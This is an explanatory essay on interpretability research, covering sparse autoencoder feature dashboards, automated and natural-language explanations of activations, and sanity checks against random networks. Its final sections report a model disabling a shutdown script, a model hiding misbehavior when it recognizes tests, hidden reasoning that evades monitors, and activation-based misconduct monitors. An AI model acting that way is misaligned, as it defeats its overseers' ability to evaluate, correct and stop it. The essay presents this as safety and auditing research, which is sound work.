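The second term is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Suppose λ is 0.1. A single feature with an activation of 3 has a penalty of 0.3 and might leave an error of 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Five features whose activations add up to 6 might leave an error of only 0.1, but their penalty is 0.6. That brings the total to 0.7, so training favors the single feature.

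Nothing in this formula rewards features that people can understand, so the team used the dashboards to check whether the features made sense to people.

### One feature's page

Feature A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. Its page shows short passages with the tokens that activate it highlighted in orange. The passages at the top, where activation is strongest, are in Arabic script. The passages further down come from lower activation ranges and are less consistent.

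The team could measure how much less tidy the weaker activations are because Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. That share is 98 percent for activations above 5 and only 25 percent for the weakest ones, so someone who read only the top examples would miss that most of the weakest activations occur on something else. Still, 25 percent is about 190 times Arabic script's share of the training tokens, and weak activations have little effect on the model's predictions.

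The feature also misses some Arabic. In one sample it didn't fire on five cases of the prefix "al-", meaning "the", but another Arabic feature fired on exactly those tokens. A page about one feature can't show which other features fire on the tokens it misses, so the team built a second view that lists every feature active in a given text.

Next, the page lists the tokens the feature promotes, meaning those whose scores rise when it is active. Here they are mainly Arabic characters and pieces of characters. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder learned only from the neurons' activations, without information about how the model used them. If the feature were just a pattern in the training text, its effects on the output would probably not match its inputs so well.

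To see the feature's effect on real passages, the team switched it off by subtracting its contribution, f × d, and running the rest of the model as usual. Blue underlines mark the tokens that became harder to predict, and red underlines mark those that became easier. In the passages shown, the Arabic tokens became harder to predict, and the only tokens that became easier were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

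The team also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model would normally continue the sequence, but it produced text in Arabic script.

This is a strong case, and a similar feature appeared in a second model trained from a different random starting point, with a correlation of 0.91 with the first. The closest neuron instead responded to a mixture of foreign languages, though Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons in larger models are easier to interpret than such examples suggest. But Bricken and colleagues chose this feature because it was easy to check. Most features, such as one about fantasy games, have no equivalent of a Unicode range, so somebody has to read the examples and decide whether they fit the explanation.

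### The blind rating

To find out whether ordinary features were also interpretable, one of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric had five parts:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in an interpretation? | 0–3 |
| Do the tokens with high activations fit it? | 0–5 |
| Do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
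| If some promoted tokens don't fit, are their effects clearly separate in size from those that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

These add up to 15, but the maximum is 14, because the fourth question doesn't apply when the third gets full marks.

Many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept at their highest activations, and the team thought earlier work had relied too much on these strongest examples. Jermyn therefore divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable but called that threshold very subjective.

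A slightly generous rater would not explain a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale. The absolute score is less certain. Jermyn, the only rater, had helped write the rubric and worked on the paper. Features also activate on far fewer tokens than neurons do, so he may sometimes have been able to guess which was which. The team also left out 460 of the 4,096 features, about 11 percent, because they never or hardly ever fired.

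Equal intervals also give extra weight to strong activations. If 900 of the 1,000 tokens that activate a feature fall in its lowest interval, those 900 tokens count for only one interval in 11. That is reasonable for judging the activations that affect the model most, but it doesn't show how often the label is right when the feature fires.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues). The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

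Two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic let the public talk to this altered model for about 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. People who would never have read a dashboard could see the effect of turning a feature up without needing an explanation of autoencoders.

The demonstration confirmed that adding a lot of this direction makes the model talk about the bridge. But it set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a level the model never reaches on its own, so it provides little evidence about how the model uses the feature in ordinary conversation. Anthropic also chose the one feature, out of millions, that the public saw. Visitors couldn't turn up a random feature and see whether the result made as much sense.

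Anthropic also reported that some of the Claude 3 Sonnet features appeared relevant to safety, and this claim drew more serious criticism than the bridge did. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, praised the experiments on the day the paper came out but thought it fell short of Casper's own predictions from earlier that month, because it hadn't shown that autoencoders could beat existing methods at a practical task. Casper was starting to worry that the work was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety research. Safety washing makes a company look more careful than it is.

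Templeton and colleagues partly addressed this criticism in the paper itself, warning readers not to infer too much from the existence of such features, since a model can represent the idea of lying without ever lying. They also described the research as preliminary, and a first demonstration on a commercial model doesn't have to beat every established tool to be worth publishing. In October 2024 the team published the kind of comparison Casper wanted, testing feature-based classifiers for harmful text against classifiers built from raw activations. But Casper's complaint was partly about publicity, and a caveat in a long technical paper reaches far fewer people than a chatbot that claims to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

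### What the autoencoder leaves out

Dashboards describe the features an autoencoder found but don't show how much it missed. To measure that, researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and see how much worse the model's predictions become. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main autoencoder preserved 79 percent of the neuron layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

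*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) argued that percentages like this make a serious loss of performance look small. Suppose a model has a prediction error of 2.0, which rises to 7.0 with a layer switched off and to 2.5 with an autoencoder in its place. The autoencoder has recovered 90 percent of the difference, but reducing a good model's error from 2.5 to 2.0 can take an enormous amount of extra training. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

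Leo Gao basically agreed and called the usual percentages misleadingly large. Neel Nanda also agreed, but said the conversion to computing power was hard to do properly and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. An incomplete set of features can plausibly still be useful, as long as readers don't assume that whatever it leaves out is absent from the model. A dashboard makes this mistake easy because it shows thousands of detailed pages and none for what is missing.

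### Dashboards for other models

Outsiders could browse Anthropic's dashboards but couldn't make new ones for Claude, because they had no access to its weights. Neuronpedia, a website Johnny Lin started in 2023, offered similar pages for open models. It began as a game in which volunteers explained neurons in GPT-2, then became a public library of autoencoder features, including those Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models in 2024.

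On Neuronpedia, readers can type in their own sentence and see whether a feature activates. This helps a skeptical reader more than prepared examples do. Someone who doubts that a feature is about Arabic script can try Hebrew, or Arabic words in Latin letters, and might prove the label wrong. Victor wanted articles to let readers challenge the author in this way.

The site also reduces the work needed for research, since a student can start with a feature's page instead of training an autoencoder. But whoever builds the pages chooses which text to search for examples.

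### One neuron, two datasets

The choice of dataset can change what a neuron appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues chose a neuron in BERT's last layer and read the sentences in a large dataset that activated it most. These seemed to share a clear pattern. When they repeated the search on another dataset, the neuron's top sentences suggested a different pattern that looked equally clear.

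Suppose the ten encyclopedia sentences that activate a neuron most are all about rivers, but the ten customer questions that activate it most are all about prices. A researcher who had only the encyclopedia would label it a river neuron. Reading more of the encyclopedia's top sentences might only make the researcher more confident in that label.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The two combine roughly as they would on a city map where each sentence is a house, similar sentences are in the same neighborhood, and the neuron measures how far north a house is. The ten northernmost houses in one dataset may all be in a neighborhood of sentences about rivers, while those in another dataset, which covers a different part of the city, are in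 a neighborhood of sentences about prices. The sentences in each group do share a topic, but the neuron doesn't represent either topic.

They distinguished between concepts that hold within one small region of the activations, across one dataset, or everywhere. Only a concept that holds everywhere justifies an unqualified label. They advised repeating each analysis on several datasets.

The lower activation ranges on a dashboard can reveal that a neuron responds strongly to rivers and weakly to prices, but only if both appear in the collection of text used. Bricken and colleagues reduced the risk of missing a meaning, but didn't remove it, by using the Pile, a very varied collection that includes code, chat logs and legal language. Their features may also be less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons because each is active on few tokens, but this needs checking. In 2026, testingthewaters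 raised much the same worry about the text used for Goodfire's neuron descriptions.

### Scoring a label

Even a fast reader who spent one minute on each dashboard would need about 68 hours for 4,096 features. For 34 million, it would take more than 60 years without a break. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 do the reading instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, using a procedure with three steps:

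1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activations, and writes a short explanation.
2. A language model reads only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which becomes the explanation's score.

Existing language models do both jobs without special training. The score is a better test of an explanation than whether it sounds right, because a wrong explanation should lead to wrong predictions. The results were discouraging, though, since only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

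A high score can also be too easy to get, for the same reason as in Tigges and colleagues' 95 percent test. According to Bricken and colleagues, Bills and colleagues mixed top examples with random text, on which a rarely active feature is nearly always at zero. Here is a made-up case with six passages:

| Passages | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 6 | 10 |
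| Third | 2 | 10 |
| Fourth to sixth | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.79, even though the explanation leads to the same prediction for an activation of 10 as for one of 2. On the first three passages alone, the predictions are all the same, so the correlation is undefined. Bricken and colleagues scored such cases as zero.

For the paper's own features, Claude wrote explanations and then predicted activations on 60 passages of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per feature. Half of the passages came from across the feature's activation range, and the analysis corrected for including so many that activate it. By this stricter measure, Claude still predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons.

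In a second test, Claude was given an explanation and asked whether the feature should promote a particular token. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent. If Claude worked out some answers and guessed the rest, it worked out about 48 percent for features and 16 percent for neurons. The test is useful because Claude had written the explanations from passages that activate the feature, and an explanation that fits those inputs but not the feature's effects would fail.

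Neither test produces a complete account of a model. The team estimated that predicting 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. A label of a few words also has to leave something out. "Arabic script" is accurate for A/1/3450, but it doesn't cover the missing prefix or the weak activations on other text, which a reader of the dashboard would quickly find.

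### Turning activations into paragraphs

Labels also describe one feature at a time, so the reader has to combine a dozen labels to understand a single token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". The method it announced describes the whole activation in a few paragraphs instead of listing features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a method in which one language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from that text alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the activation's information. A sparse autoencoder uses the same idea, with a short list of active features instead of a paragraph.

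Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer at first writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so the researchers begin by training both models on examples. To make these, they cut texts off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

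After that they stop supplying summaries. For each activation, h, the verbalizer writes a text, z, and the reconstructor's attempt, AR(z), gives the error:

‖h − AR(z)‖².

Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by giving higher rewards to texts that lead to smaller errors. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the texts it receives. A penalty discourages large departures from the verbalizer's earlier writing.

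The researchers measured success as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The texts also became more informative about things like a user's occupation, which the researchers could infer from the context. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method.

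### Why fluent text can mislead

A low reconstruction error doesn't make the text true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the error formula doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation, so in principle the two models could develop a private code. The summaries and the penalty keep the text readable, but they also give it its style. The paragraphs have bold topic headings because Claude's summaries had them, so this format isn't evidence that the model's activations are organized the same way.

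Some of the content in machine-written explanations is false. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The explanation for the end of that line correctly mentioned a humorous verse and the word "rabbit", which the model went on to use as its rhyme. It also quoted a "Foolish poetry!" header and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

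The researchers call this confabulation, and found that the false details usually fit the text's theme. For example, an explanation of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. One possible reason is that the reconstructor is judged by how close its output is to the original activation, and a wrong king from the right dynasty may still produce a close match. Training would then do little to remove the error. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the prompt, but a false statement about what the model intends is much harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with.

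They advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring tokens. This is sensible but not foolproof, because a verbalizer that tends to produce a certain unfounded motive could do so at every token.

Interventions are a better check. In the couplet, the researchers rewrote the explanation so that the rabbit became a mouse, "habit" became "house" and the carrot became cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the results, Δ, and added it to the model's activation at the end of the first line:

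h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖.

Here α sets the strength, so an α of 0.5 adds a push half as long as the activation. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. The result is decent evidence that the explanation described a plan the model was using, but it doesn't show that the explanation's other sentences were accurate. The researchers changed every mention of the rabbit at once, and they would probably have got "mouse" whether or not the explanation mentioned the white jacket.

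The most convincing case involves a bug in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it answered one prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The explanations led them to this cause, which they could confirm without relying on the explanations.

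Such confirmation isn't available when the researchers use the method to find cases where a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They can't observe the suspicion directly, so they check whether mentions of testing in the explanations vary as expected. These mentions are more frequent in evaluations than in real conversations, and less frequent after the researchers make a test more realistic. This supports using their frequency to compare groups of conversations, but it is weaker support for believing any one explanation, which may be confabulated.

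Anthropic told the public that the method turns "Claude's thoughts into text", a phrase that is easier to remember than a list of limitations. A second model writes the text after training that rewarded reconstruction, but the output looks like a report from Claude. Unlike dashboard readers, who see the examples next to the label, readers of these paragraphs have to find the evidence themselves, and fluent writing makes that feel less necessary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made checking easier by releasing their training code, trained versions for popular open models and a demonstration on Neuronpedia.

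### From explanations to monitors

Demand for such tools has grown because researchers can rely less on what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model has done something harmful, investigators also want to know what it was "thinking" at the time. In a related task, automated auditors that used the natural language method were better than those with other tools at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and they sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

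An auditor can follow up a false lead and drop it, but a monitor that reads every conversation has to be much more accurate because misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve misconduct, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises about 10,090 alarms, of which 90 are real. Investigators would have to look through about 112 alarms for each real case, and the monitor would still miss 10 cases.

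According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

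## The 2024 case for treating striking pictures as evidence

Researchers who read dashboards and machine-written explanations often have to judge by eye whether a result is real. Olah and Jermyn defended this practice in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024). They argued that some patterns are so intricate that seeing one is good evidence of something real, even without a statistical test. They limited this claim by setting conditions that rule out many misleading pictures.

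### What four datasets have in common

Olah and Jermyn's first example, Anscombe's quartet, comes from a 1973 paper by the statistician Francis Anscombe. Each of the four datasets has 11 points, and their summaries are almost identical:

| Summary | Value in all four datasets |
|---|---|
| Mean of x | 9 |
| Mean of y | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of x | 3.32 |
| Standard deviation of y | 2.03 |
| Correlation | 0.82 |
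| Best-fitting line | y = 3 + 0.5x |

The first dataset is a loose cloud of points around the line. The second is a smooth curve that rises and then bends down. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a straight line and one sits far above it. In the fourth, ten points have an x of 8, and the remaining point, with an x of 19, produces the whole correlation.

A correlation of 0.82 is a good summary only if the reader already knows that the data look like the first dataset. Olah and Jermyn think researchers in mature sciences usually have this kind of prior knowledge. Physicists can design an experiment to compare general relativity with a specific rival theory, and one well-chosen measurement may be enough to decide between them. But a physicist in the 1800s who wanted to explain why the Sun shines would not have known to consider nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability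 researchers are closer to the position of that physicist, because they still disagree about whether "feature" is a useful concept.

They also suspect that researchers like standard measurements because these are easy to defend. A line plot with error bars looks scientific even when nobody has checked that the quantity on the axis tracks the property of interest. The error bars show only how precisely researchers measured that quantity.

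### A better score with worse features

Their example of such a mistake came from their own team. The usual penalty for training a sparse autoencoder grows in proportion to each feature's activation, so the autoencoder reports activations that are too low. Suppose the correct activation is 3 and the penalty equals the activation, f. Training minimizes

(3 − f)² + f,

which is lowest at f = 2.5. Jermyn and three colleagues described an alternative in Anthropic's February 2024 update. They replaced the penalty with

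(A/B) tanh(Bf),

where tanh is a function that rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1. With A and B both set to 1, the best f is about 2.995. Weak activations still face almost the full penalty, which pushes them to zero, but strong ones barely shrink.

By the usual measures, the new autoencoders were a clear improvement. For a given number of active features, they preserved more of the model's performance, often by a wide margin. But when the team looked at the features, they were much harder to interpret. Many fired far too often, the most frequent on over 10 percent of tokens. The team tried a wide range of values for A and B and several changes to the autoencoder, but could not fix the problem.

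This supports Olah and Jermyn's warning, though measurement also helped explain what had gone wrong. After seeing the bad features, the researchers knew to check how often each one fired. In Anthropic's January 2025 update, the team recommended a recipe that again uses a tanh penalty, combined with a threshold below which a feature counts as off. They offered it as a starting point for other groups but did not report how readable its features were.

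### The signal of structure

Without a statistical test, researchers need another way to tell whether a pattern is real. Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure*, which they define as "any structure in one's qualitative observations which cannot be an artifact of measurement". The structure must also have no possible source other than the object under study, but researchers don't need to be able to explain it yet.

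A researcher who relies on this signal therefore has to rule out noise, the instrument, and anything else that went into making the picture. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells meet the standard because a flawed microscope can blur or distort a view but can't produce rows of neat compartments. Olah and Jermyn's other examples include Google's DeepDream images and the arcs in the weights between curve detectors.

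They say such patterns are convincing even when somebody has picked the best ones, so it doesn't matter if Hooke looked at hundreds of dull objects before finding cells. Whether this is true of other pictures depends on how detailed they are. Suppose each of the 25 weights in a five-by-five grid were positive or negative at random. The chance of getting one exact pattern, such as a particular arc, is 1 in about 33.6 million. If people would see a meaningful shape in 1,000 different patterns, the chance of getting one of them is about 1 in 34,000. Someone who looked through 3,000 grids and published the best one would have about a 9 percent chance of finding such a shape by luck.

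Those odds are too high for one small grid to be conclusive. They would be even higher in a network where neighboring weights tend to be similar, because smooth shapes would be more common. The evidence for the curve detectors is much stronger because the detectors for other angles have arcs rotated to match. A second arc at the expected angle confirms a prediction, and the odds of it appearing by chance would again be 1 in 33.6 million.

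Researchers can also explain a real pattern incorrectly. Geirhos and colleagues built circuits in which a unit's synthesized images showed donuts, even though the unit responded to photographs of feathers. The donut image came from structure in the network, but that structure played no part in how the network handled photographs. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that people could argue over how to interpret the arcs. Their test can establish that there is something to explain, but researchers still need experiments to find out what it is.

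### Saliency maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered to a network's decision, depend on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output end. At each stage they made new maps and compared them with the originals. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change completely once all the learned weights have been replaced.

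| Method | Result as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient (how much each pixel affects the score) | Maps changed |
| GradCAM (a coarser map from a late layer) | Maps changed |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative values on the way back) | Maps stayed the same |
| Guided GradCAM (the last two combined) | Maps stayed the same |
| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the outline of the object stayed visible |

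In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it.

The methods in the last row of the table show how this happens. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 1, 1 and 0, where the 1s are part of a pen stroke. A random network might have gradients of 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.9. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives 0, −0.3, 0.8 and 0. Another random network might give 0, 0.6, −0.2 and 0. The two maps have opposite signs at both stroke pixels, but anyone looking only at the magnitudes will see the stroke in both, because the background is always zero.

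Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that outlines objects without using any network. They warned of confirmation bias. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will accept an outline of the bird as an explanation.

However, these tests can be too harsh. If a photograph contains one central object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. It had failed earlier partly because of the images that Adebayo and colleagues used.

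Olah and Jermyn explicitly exclude saliency maps because, they write, some of these maps mostly reflect the original photograph. Their striking appearance is therefore not evidence about the network, and researchers need a separate argument or experiment. Olah and Jermyn could say this with confidence in 2024 because Adebayo and colleagues had run the tests six years earlier. In 2017, a researcher who saw a crisp outline of a bird might well have thought it too detailed to come from anywhere but the network.

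### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Feature dashboards have a similar weakness, because they show a network applied to text that already has plenty of structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary trained models with several randomized versions:

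- One had random weights throughout, with the same average size and spread as the trained ones.
- Another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start, and randomized the rest.
- A third was the model exactly as it stood before training.
- A control kept the trained weights but gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, so that "river" never looked the same twice.

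For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanations to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

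The result arises partly because the control, a random network, still treats the same token the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires only on "river". The explanation "the word river" is then correct and easy to check, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

Heap and colleagues could better tell the networks apart by measuring the entropy of each feature's strongest activations, or how widely they were spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight words for bodies of water has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract ideas. It tended to be lower in the randomized models and didn't rise in the same way. The researchers concluded that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders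 have succeeded on trained models, but they did not conclude that autoencoders fail on them.

This case also falls outside Olah and Jermyn's claim. They say that when several things interact, such as a network and an input, researchers must consider each as a possible source of a pattern. A dashboard full of neatly highlighted passages therefore isn't a signal of structure in the network. The better evidence for the Arabic script feature was that switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which a random network can't do at all.

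*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Google's Gemma-2-2B model, this version's average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Its readable features included time expressions about future events and deadlines.

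A direction that must stay close to its random starting point still has a lot of room to learn. It can have a cosine of 0.8 with that starting point and also a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction that training favors, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, a common measure of reconstruction fell to 0.58, from 0.85 for full training. When they fixed the weights that determine what activates each feature, about 30 percent of features still scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

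The other experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is a stronger criticism of numbers than of pictures. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and tested four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best found 43 percent.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent responses at some points in its brain because it didn't correct for the number of points tested. If a scan has 10,000 points and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will appear to respond.

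*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" as a name for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain none. The researchers gave 300 film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing, even though this version of BERT had learned nothing.

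The remedy they propose is to run the same analysis on many random networks and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. With B random networks, of which k match or beat it, the p-value is

(k + 1)/(B + 1).

If 7 out of 100 random networks do as well, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so the check needn't take much computation.

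They applied this test to three published kinds of claim, with 100 random networks each time:

| What the probe looked for | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, in BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none clearly beat the random networks |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| The location of places, in a small Pythia model | The final layers clearly beat the random networks |

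For the third test, they randomized the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. A researcher who compared the full model only with guessing would credit the later layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

Olah and Jermyn's conditions also exclude these examples, because a few scattered points in a scan are not an intricate pattern and a probe's accuracy is the kind of single number Olah and Jermyn distrust. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them, so the two positions are closer than the titles suggest.

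A picture can show real structure in a network and still mislead readers about how the network works, a problem the signal of structure doesn't address. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A diagram that shows only A predicts the output perfectly for every input, and so does a diagram that shows only B. Both describe real structure, but each omits a path, so a reader of either would misunderstand the network. An intervention can reveal the error. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the diagram with only B predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose a missing path.

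### Whether pictures persuade people by themselves

Pictures might also make people believe a claim for reasons unrelated to what the pictures show. Psychologists have studied this most thoroughly with brain scans. In McCabe and Castel's *Seeing is believing* (2008), 156 students read three short articles that described invented studies and contained deliberate mistakes. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities involve the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense.

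Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings. In a second experiment, 128 students rated articles with brain images above those with a colorful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans as lie detectors, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with its conclusion. McCabe and Castel gave effect sizes of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which they described as small to medium. The second result was fragile, because it was statistically significant only in a test that ignored the possibility that brain images might lower ratings.

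Other psychologists who wanted to build on the finding couldn't reproduce it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, then ran ten replications, seven online and three on paper, with nearly 2,000 people. Combining their data with the original results, they concluded that a brain image has little or no influence. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the effect ran from about 0 to 0.14 points on the four-point scale. An effect at the top of that range would be equivalent to 14 readers in 100 raising their rating by one point.

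There are some exceptions. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect in four experiments but found one in a fifth, where people could compare brain images directly with other graphics. Pictures also seem to matter more for quick judgments of simple claims. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which people judged trivia, such as whether macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. They more often judged a statement true if a picture of its subject appeared next to it, although a photograph of macadamia nuts is not evidence about their ancestry.

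This is mildly reassuring for interpretability. If a brain scan hardly makes a bad argument more convincing, a beautiful diagram probably doesn't win over many careful readers by itself. But the brain images only repeated what the article said, so the comparison doesn't cover pictures that are the main evidence for a claim, as interpretability figures often are. Saliency maps misled people because they appeared to show what a good explanation would show.

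The readers were also mostly students and members of the public, who had no stake in the subject and rated one page at a time, whereas an interpretability researcher may spend months on an idea that began with a figure. A more relevant experiment would show researchers figures from both trained and random networks and ask which ones show something the network learned. If they did little better than guessing, the field would have good reason to print a random control next to every such figure. Asking how confident they felt would not be enough, because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments on synthetic images.

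### DeepMind's case for measured tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a different lesson from the same difficulties. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team agreed that researchers can easily fool themselves, but recommended measuring progress on "proxy tasks". These are objective tests that researchers can run on today's models and that track a larger goal, such as detecting a model that is secretly working against its developers.

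The team's main evidence was its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features, and came to think it had learned little from this, because nobody could say what a lower but still nonzero error meant. It learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did similarly poorly at making a model forget information. They were useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

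Olah and Jermyn would probably agree with much of this, since reconstruction error is the kind of number they warned about. But when a number misleads, they look at the data in more detail, while DeepMind's team looks for a number more clearly connected to something people want.

One of the team's favorite examples is Anthropic's safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0 percent, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than those from simpler methods. Neel Nanda cited the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave that month, as a reason to judge methods by objective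 tasks.

The simplest method may be to read the model's written reasoning instead of looking inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, DeepMind's researchers read its reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions. They added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, and it complied every time. A team that began with an elaborate diagram of the model's activations might have taken weeks to reach the same answer.

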